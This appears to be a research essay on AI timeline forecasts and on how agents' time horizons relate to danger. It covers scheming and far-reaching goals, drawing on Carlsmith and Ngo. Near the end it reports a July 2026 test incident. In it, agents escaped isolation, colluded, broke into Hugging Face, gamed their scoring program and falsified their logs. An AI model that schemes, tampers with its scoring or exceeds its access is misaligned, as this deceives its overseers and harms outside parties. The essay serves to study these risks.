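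AI research also looked well suited to short-horizon training. Developers have huge amounts of code to train models on and could record their own engineers' keystrokes. Much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking behind the experiment.

Cotra therefore gave significant weight to the new possibility that most of the compute would go into scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain, with only a little reinforcement learning on top. The horizon would then be about one second, compared with 32 seconds at the centre of her short band. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Alexander attributes to her model, cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one second moves the forecast 2.7 years earlier, and cutting it from 8.8 hours moves it eight years earlier. She also found that her 2020 figure for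 computation per dollar was nearly ten times too low, and correcting it moves the forecast another 1.8 years earlier. She didn't say how much each change contributed, but she ranked the lower bar for transformative AI first and the shorter horizons second.

The order of events she expected has held up so far. Coding agents became useful to AI researchers before anyone had trained a model that learns new skills as efficiently as a person. By spring 2026, according to Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on easily checked software, her median for "AI research parity" was early 2030. Parity is the point at which an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. It is easier to reach than transformative AI, so the move from 2040 to 2030 overstates how much her view changed.

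### The 24-hour forecast

In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought recent growth might have been faster, so that month she forecast a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

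Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

METR's November results put recent models' horizons at about 40 hours, or a working week. That is at the top of the range she gave in January and well short of her guess in March. So the simple extrapolation underestimated growth, but the correction, which relied on one very uncertain result, may have gone too far.

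This is hard to settle because the test suite changed. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 in November would mean a doubling every five months, but the doubling time on the new suite is 3.6 months, so hours on the two suites probably aren't equivalent.

### Davidson's model and Crox's corrections

Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023) kept Cotra's comparison between the compute that training needs and the compute that developers can buy, and added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up research before they can do all of it. Horizon length entered the model only as one of the considerations behind a single training requirement of about 10^36 FLOP, which falls between Cotra's medians for the medium and long bands. The model predicted that AI capable of automating the whole economy would arrive around 2040.

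In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox replaced two inputs to Davidson's model. He raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's data. He also revised the training requirement for full automation to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and Davidson's model assumes that automating all tasks takes a million times more training compute than automating 1% of them.

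| Inputs changed | Predicted full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth only | late 2034 |
| Training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox gives "around 2030" as the overall answer, with a range of scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

The lower requirement moved the date more than the faster growth did. Crox reduced the requirement 5,000-fold, more than the gap between two of Cotra's horizon bands. If long horizons were partly why Davidson's figure was so high, the reduction also corrects an error about horizons. But Crox inferred the new figure from how much work AI could already do, so his calculation can't show how much of the reduction is due to horizon length. The 2.5% was also a judgement, from a plausible range of 1% to 10%.

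Crox's central scenario has the overall pace of AI progress barely speeding up in 2026 and 2027, which already looks too slow. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

### How much of the 2020 error came from the horizon

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander applied Crox's comparison to Cotra's model. He reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected. Crox's own figures are 12-fold actual growth and 2.5-fold expected growth, so the gap may have been larger. Alexander attributes the gap mainly to algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, and Epoch AI found a threefold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the faster algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the difference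 between 3.6 and 10.7. Longer training runs, which Cotra left out, probably explain much of the rest.

Alexander points out that her estimate was based on an image classification task that was already easy, with the simplest improvements already made, and that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks. Even without the caution she added, her evidence implied only a 1.7-fold gain a year.

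The estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* broadly support the threefold figure. Crox notes an objection to that figure, which is that Epoch AI's method confuses cheaper ways of running existing models with better ways of training new ones. He uses 1.5-fold in his conservative scenario.

Faster growth makes every horizon multiplier cheaper in years. At 10.7-fold, a thousandfold multiplier costs

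ln(1,000) / ln(10.7) = 6.91 / 2.37 ≈ 2.9 years

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from a tenfold longer horizon | From a thousandfold | From a billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 year | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |

This comparison of the two errors assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate from the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 until it reaches the median requirement for each of Cotra's bands. It ignores her limits on spending, so its dates are earlier than her model's.

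| Horizon band | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 2047 | 2035 |

Correcting the growth rate makes the medium band's date almost ten years earlier. Switching from the medium band to the short one at the old growth rate makes the date about six years earlier. Alexander is therefore right that growth mattered more, but an error in the horizon could still have shifted the date by more than half as much. With the corrected growth rate, the short and medium bands' dates are only about three years apart.

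The two errors also overlap. If developers find a way to teach a long task through short exercises, they need less compute to train a model to a given level of skill. One forecaster could count that as algorithmic progress and another as a shorter effective horizon.

### Whether the horizon bands cancel out

Alexander gives another reason to think that horizons hardly mattered. He argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so a model that used only horizons of hours to days would give almost the same answer.

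Averaging across the three horizon bands works for the middle of the forecast. With Cotra's weights, the average of their medians on a logarithmic scale is about 1.7 × 10^34 FLOP, compared with 3 × 10^34 for the medium band alone. But the errors from the shorter and longer bands cancel only if the true horizon is near the middle. If it is a few seconds, all the weight on longer horizons pushes the estimate upward.

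The cancellation also fails for early dates. The short band's median requirement becomes affordable in roughly 2036, so with that band alone the model would have given transformative AI about a 50% chance by then, compared with 15% for the full model. Alexander complains that the model put less than 10% on dates as early as today's median forecasts. More weight on short horizons would have raised that number, and so would accounting for uncertainty in the inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the falling price of compute.

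Alexander also says that the differences between bands hardly matter when the whole range covers twelve orders of magnitude. But the medians of the short and long bands are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of that range.

His last argument confuses two kinds of horizon. He takes METR's results to rule out the "seconds" anchor, since agents could already complete tasks that take people longer than seconds and still weren't AGI. But that anchor describes how long a model works before it gets feedback in training, and a model that learned almost everything from one-second data points could still have a 12-hour time horizon.

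### From a cost to a yardstick

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence. The forecast behind the scenario extrapolated METR's trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with some allowance for the difference between clean, automatically scored tasks and real work. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" future. The underlying model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, distrusted it enough to use 2030 instead.

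Its successor, the AI Futures Model, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version related time horizons to effective compute, then used that relationship to estimate the compute corresponding to the horizon an automated coder was assumed to need. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places the AI Futures Model in the same tradition as Cotra's and Davidson's models.

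If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year while horizons have doubled every seven months, horizons have grown only as the square root of effective compute. A thousandfold longer horizon then corresponds to about a million times the effective compute, far more than Cotra's multiplier implies. If horizons have instead doubled every 3.6 months, it corresponds to about 1,200 times the effective compute, close to her multiplier. This doesn't confirm her multiplier, because the extra compute also made models larger and better at short tasks.

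In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reduced the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

A rough calculation shows that the required horizon matters less than whether growth speeds up. The calculation starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

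| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 11 | October 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three working years | 12.6 | April 2030 | July 2028 |

Under steady growth, tripling the required horizon adds six months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, tripling the requirement adds only two months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

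Forecasters call this second kind of growth superexponential. Greenblatt thinks it has already begun on software that is easy to check, where an agent that fixed all its own mistakes could complete tasks of any length.

Cotra raises a similar possibility, based on the structure of long projects. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but most months-long projects are collections of shorter tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and delegate while others did the work, and together they might be able to complete a project of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

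Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In a comparison of their views that AI Futures Project published, Lifland says Kokotajlo thinks agents need only reach a point where their abilities grow faster than the length of the tasks they have to do. Lifland doesn't feel he fully understands this argument, and he attributes much of their overall disagreement to intuition.

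### Replacing the yardstick

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had lost confidence in time horizon as the main input to their forecasts. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they didn't know what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about superexponential growth, which could change the forecast enormously.

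*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version of this method, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A third method used AI companies' revenue.

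The end point is easier to define for uplift than for horizons, but the starting point is hard to measure. Staff surveys at Anthropic gave an uplift of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo was reassured that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs to each by judgement, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

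In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that actual progress was at about 65% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. In August the estimate was 70% to 90%.

The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" for 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. By this estimate, the speedup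 was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The simple extrapolations behind the new forecast extend trends in research judgement, uplift and the share of Anthropic's work that is automated. None uses time horizons, and they mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The revision depends heavily on a single imprecise estimate from METR, which wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's total speed-up. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, the low end implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2.

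### Slower forecasts and a forecaster who moved both ways

Some forecasters always thought agents were further off. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that AI able to replace any remote worker would arrive around 2045. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times longer than its co-authors expected. Six months later, it still held a "not-so-fast" view and cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said the bottleneck was "actually making it work". The dates in both forecasts are still in the future. The acceleration in 2026 is evidence against both, but more directly against FutureSearch's, which concerns coding. Erdil's covers many kinds of work that METR doesn't measure.

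A few months of horizon data led Greenblatt to revise his forecasts considerably. At the start of 2025, he thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August was a real possibility, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. He estimated that 80% success on month-long tasks was about four years away and halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. His median for full automation moved from about January 2032 to January 2034.

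Then Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding models beat his expectations. By spring 2026 he put the 2025 doubling time at about three and a half months, and in the Redwood Research post he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Horizons were only part of the reason. He had also watched agents do months of easily checked work, and he expected a large increase in training compute. He warned that his numbers were unstable and that he had changed them noticeably within a week.

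### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Made | Horizon assumption | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: transformative AI, median about 2050 | September 2020 | Training horizons from 1 second to 32 years multiply compute | Cannot be scored yet; assumed growth in effective compute was far too low |
| Cotra: transformative AI, median 2040 | 2022 | Short training horizons more likely to be enough | Cannot be scored yet |
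| Davidson: full automation around 2040 | 2023 | Included in one training requirement | Cannot be scored yet; assumed growth was far too low |
| *Takeoff speeds update*: full automation around 2030 | 2025 | None; requirement inferred from work already automated | Cannot be scored yet; expected little speed-up from AI in 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: most likely year 2027 | April 2025 | Time horizon measures progress towards a superhuman coder | Cannot be scored yet; pace about 65% of the scenario's in February, 70–90% in August |
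| Erdil: replacement for any remote worker around 2045 | April 2025 | Not an extrapolation of horizons | Cannot be scored yet |
| FutureSearch: superhuman coders take three times longer than co-authors expected | April 2025 | Same forecast, slower progress | Cannot be scored yet |
| Greenblatt: 80% success on month-long tasks in about four years | August 2025 | Extrapolated time horizon | Cannot be scored yet; horizons have since grown faster |
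| Cotra: 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Doubling about twice a year, or slightly faster | Too low; about 40 hours in November, on a new suite |
| Cotra: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | Recent fast growth continues | Cannot be scored until the year ends; about 40 hours in November |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt): just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Spring 2026 | Superexponential growth on easily checked software | Cannot be scored yet |
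| AI Futures Project: automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | April 2026 | An 80% horizon of one year is enough | Cannot be scored yet |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | November 2026 | No horizon in the simple extrapolations | Cannot be scored yet |

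## What longer horizons imply about when trained agents become dangerous

Horizon length bears on the danger of AI agents in three ways. People often conflate them, but any one could hold without the others. If agents can learn long tasks only through long and expensive training, dangerous agents should arrive late. If longer training episodes give agents longer-term goals, the way developers train agents affects how dangerous they are. And if a particular harm would take a skilled person a week, agents with much shorter time horizons shouldn't be able to cause it.

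### Whether expensive training would delay danger

Cotra's 2020 model was about economic transformation, but it also suggested that agents able to carry out months-long harmful plans without human direction were decades away, because training them seemed to require episodes that lasted months.

This inference is partly right. If every update to a model had to wait for a month of real-world events, 1,000 updates would take 83 years, however much compute the developer had. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't repeatedly wait a year before rewarding it.

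The mistake was to assume that agents could learn the skill only in this way. By November 2026 they were completing checkable tasks that take a person about a week, with far less compute than a full set of week-long episodes would need. Some dangerous skills are checkable too. For example, a program can detect whether an agent has broken into a computer. Carlsmith gives a software vulnerability as an example of something people can confirm once someone points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. Agents are therefore likely to learn to break into computers relatively early. Keeping up a deception for a year gives slower and more ambiguous feedback, so the training required could still delay harms that depend on such deception.

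### Goals within an episode and beyond it

Carlsmith's main subject is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. A schemer needs a goal that extends past the end of the episode, because otherwise it has no reason to care what happens afterwards.

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period whose outcomes training can penalise a model for ignoring. If a model acts at noon and training adjusts it according to what happens up to one o'clock, the episode is that hour. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about later consequences. The episode can't be longer than the training run. If training lasts from January to July, no update can reflect anything that an action caused more than six months later.

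Developers usually use "episode" more loosely, for a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation, which may not be an episode in the strict sense. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent chooses each day between a reward of 1 for itself and a reward of 10 for the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode in the strict sense, training should teach the agent to take the 1. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple policy gradient agents did this. But some agents trained by another method, Q-learning, chose the 10 for the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. Knowing where each episode ends therefore isn't enough for a developer to tell how far ahead training encourages an agent to look.

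A model might acquire a goal that extends past the incentivized episode because goals don't usually include a time limit. If it gets five minutes for each maths problem in training, it may learn to want the problem solved without the five-minute limit becoming part of the goal. It may also measure time in actions, such as clicks, rather than by the calendar, so a limit of 100 clicks might last a few minutes in training and several weeks in an office.

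Training does penalize such a goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem this century, it gets no reward, and training makes such letters less likely. Developers can also create these conflicts deliberately, for example by offering a coin-collecting model fewer gold coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and training it to refuse. This works best before the model has situational awareness, meaning that it understands it is in training and what training rewards. After that, a model that wants coins forever may refuse the offer just so that developers don't change its goal.

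In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and co-authors consider it likely that models will learn "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. They expect most such goals to come from generalisation. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. A model that learned to follow instructions in short conversations might likewise follow them through a months-long project. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler for a network to represent than the same goal with one.

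Ngo and co-authors also describe how training could favour the long-term version of a goal. For example, a coding agent might have the goal of using as much computing power as possible, while training rewards it for using little. If it plans only for the current task, it uses a lot and loses reward, and training removes the habit. But an agent that plans for the years after training uses little during training, so it gets full reward and keeps its goal.

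Carlsmith doubts that training could easily turn the short-sighted agent into the far-sighted one. Training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to increase its reward. An agent that plans slightly further ahead may still have no reason to hold back. He doesn't rule the change out, because networks have so many parameters that intuitions about which small steps are available can easily be wrong.

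### How much the length of an episode matters

Longer episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about the distant future. A model that trains on month-long episodes gets no reward for what happens next century, and it loses reward if it neglects this month's work for the sake of next century. Carlsmith therefore thinks the basic argument against goals beyond the episode is as strong for a month as for five minutes. He still expects longer episodes to increase the risk somewhat, because they give a model practice at reasoning about distant consequences, a skill that a schemer also needs. He says this is partly an intuition that he can't fully justify.

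Longer episodes also create a danger even if the model has no goals beyond the episode. Suppose no AI could seize control of its reward, or of anything else important, for at least six months. A model that cares only about reward within a one-week episode has no reason to help with an attempt to seize control, and might even report other AIs planning one. If the episode lasted a year instead, the model could benefit from the attempt.

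Short episodes don't guarantee short-sighted goals either. A company that wants higher profits next year can reward an AI today for decisions that look likely to produce them. If the company judges well, the AI may come to aim at next year's profit, even though no training update depended on that profit. Carlsmith points out that these judgments are less informative than waiting for the results. The company may not be able to tell an AI that pursues profit responsibly from one that would harm other people to get it, whereas the following year's events would reveal the difference. So training meant to produce one long-term goal could produce another.

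In ordinary safety training, developers also teach models to consider distant consequences. They want a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade, and they teach this in conversations that last minutes.

### Long skills from short training

Agents seem to have acquired much of their ability at long tasks from pretraining and from training on shorter tasks. If so, an agent's time horizon is weak evidence of how far ahead its training rewarded it for looking. An agent with a time horizon of a week may never have received a training update that depended on what happened a week after it acted.

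If an agent became good at long projects through feedback that arrived within minutes, it never lost reward for ignoring what a project would lead to next month, so there is one less reason to expect it to have far-reaching goals. Carlsmith gives an example of how much such an agent might still achieve. A person wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about the reward for each proposal. If the person can recognise good steps, a series of them could lead to the billion dollars, even though the AI never aims further ahead than its next reward.

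He thinks people could use AI in this way for much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as checking code for bugs or running short experiments. But he expects companies to train agents with long-term goals anyway, because those agents may be more competitive.

Training on short tasks doesn't show that an agent's goals are short-term. Whatever let its skills generalize from short tasks to long ones may have extended its goals too. For example, when InstructGPT followed instructions in French, both its ability to understand them and its tendency to obey them had generalized from English. Skill at long tasks also makes a far-reaching goal more dangerous, because an agent that can't carry out a plan is unlikely to achieve such a goal. Ngo and co-authors note that even an agent that runs for only a few hours could pursue a far-reaching goal by starting new copies of itself.

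Measuring the time horizon therefore can't replace testing what an agent aims at. One possible test is to offer an agent a real choice between reward in its current task and a larger gain after the task ends. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes early plans to study what AI systems are likely to do, rather than what they can do. This is difficult because models usually recognise a test and behave better during it. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, but doesn't know whether it can make them realistic enough.

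### Time horizons as warning thresholds

The best-known threshold in hours is informal. In September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein said in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR would be much more concerned about agents with a 40-hour time horizon. Companies might then delegate weeks of AI research to them. The fear is that research would speed up so much that one company gained enormous power, or that methods for testing and supervising AI stopped working before anyone noticed.

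Rein added that METR didn't really know where the threshold was. An earlier METR trial had made him less confident, because it found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% and that the developers badly misjudged the effect. People might also struggle to specify a week of work clearly enough to delegate it. Even unlimited AI labour might not speed up research much if computing power and data were the bottleneck.

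Rein expected horizons to reach about 16 hours by autumn 2026 if they kept doubling every four months. They had reached about 40 hours by November, and the faster progress METR estimated at Anthropic that autumn is roughly what Rein's 40-hour heuristic would predict. But METR had changed its tasks since Rein suggested the heuristic, and one match isn't enough to show that anything special happens at 40 hours.

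METR would also have had trouble noticing when agents crossed the threshold, because its previous task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Developers have mostly defined their thresholds by the work an AI could replace or how much it would speed up progress. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set its "high" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. One sign that a model had reached the "critical" threshold was a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at an AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

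Anthropic's policy also had an earlier checkpoint that was close to a time horizon and was meant to prompt closer testing. A model reached it if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. For autonomous operation, OpenAI's framework described an ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, but didn't specify a number of hours.

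There are good reasons not to rely on horizon length alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and don't show how well people still supervise AI research. They propose also tracking what agents have permission to do, how often AI errors escape review and how often AI systems subvert controls. The same agent could pose very different risks at two companies if one reviews every change it makes and the other lets it start training runs overnight.

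A 50% success rate is also the wrong standard for many harms. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a well-defended system each time it tries. Over 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If failed attempts have no consequences, the harm can happen long before the agent's 50% horizon reaches the length of the task. If a single failure would expose the whole plan, as in a secret attempt to seize power, a cautious agent might not try even with an 80% chance of success.

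### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to turn known software flaws into working attacks on practice targets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the first agents to look for a way to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible.

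Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the scoring program expected. They kept going because they believed the program would also check how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and stealing answers seems to have mattered less. Some also falsified parts of the records of their actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the scoring program rather than people.

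This harm didn't require a long-term goal. A model whose only goal is a high score on its current task has a reason to tamper with the scoring if it gets the chance, as Carlsmith had warned. He suggested giving a model that chance under controlled conditions to reveal its goals, and OpenAI's test came close to doing so by accident. The agents also stopped pursuing Hugging Face when they found nothing useful there about the scoring, though many of their runs ended at about the same time.

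Concern for their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that others could learn from the result. Some arranged for information to reach the group after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose by helping, but a model that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. Wijk and colleagues found that agents that joined the attack were generally inclined to help their peers. These agents did care about what happened after their own run ended, but apparently only about other agents' scores in the same few days.

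Whether this counts as a goal beyond the episode in Carlsmith's sense depends on how the agents were trained, which was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. If agents that shared information tended to get help in return, training could have rewarded sharing even though each agent was scored separately, but this is only a guess. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such misbehaviour.

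The incident also exposes a weakness in thresholds based on time horizon, which METR measures one agent at a time. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In June, METR had been unable to settle on a time horizon for one of the models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because it cheated so often.

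The evidence about the agents' motives is limited because the investigators read the agents' reasoning with the help of AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and didn't assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

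### Whether institutions set the pace

An agent that can do a week's work changes little in society until organisations give it that work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative, but expect its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, a time horizon is a poor guide to when many harms will arrive, because a capable agent may go unused or be tightly restricted for years.

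This argument is strongest for harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as job losses. It doesn't apply to misbehaviour during testing. The July agents broke into another company's systems during an internal evaluation, so no business had to adopt them first. Automated AI research also needs little adoption, since it could happen inside a single company that already wants it.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that alignment should be only one of many defences, and that society's resilience is the most neglected. The July incident supports their argument. The agents could communicate because OpenAI's isolation failed, and before the attack one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. Hugging Face then cut off the agents' access. Better security at either company might have prevented the break-in, whatever the agents' goals were.
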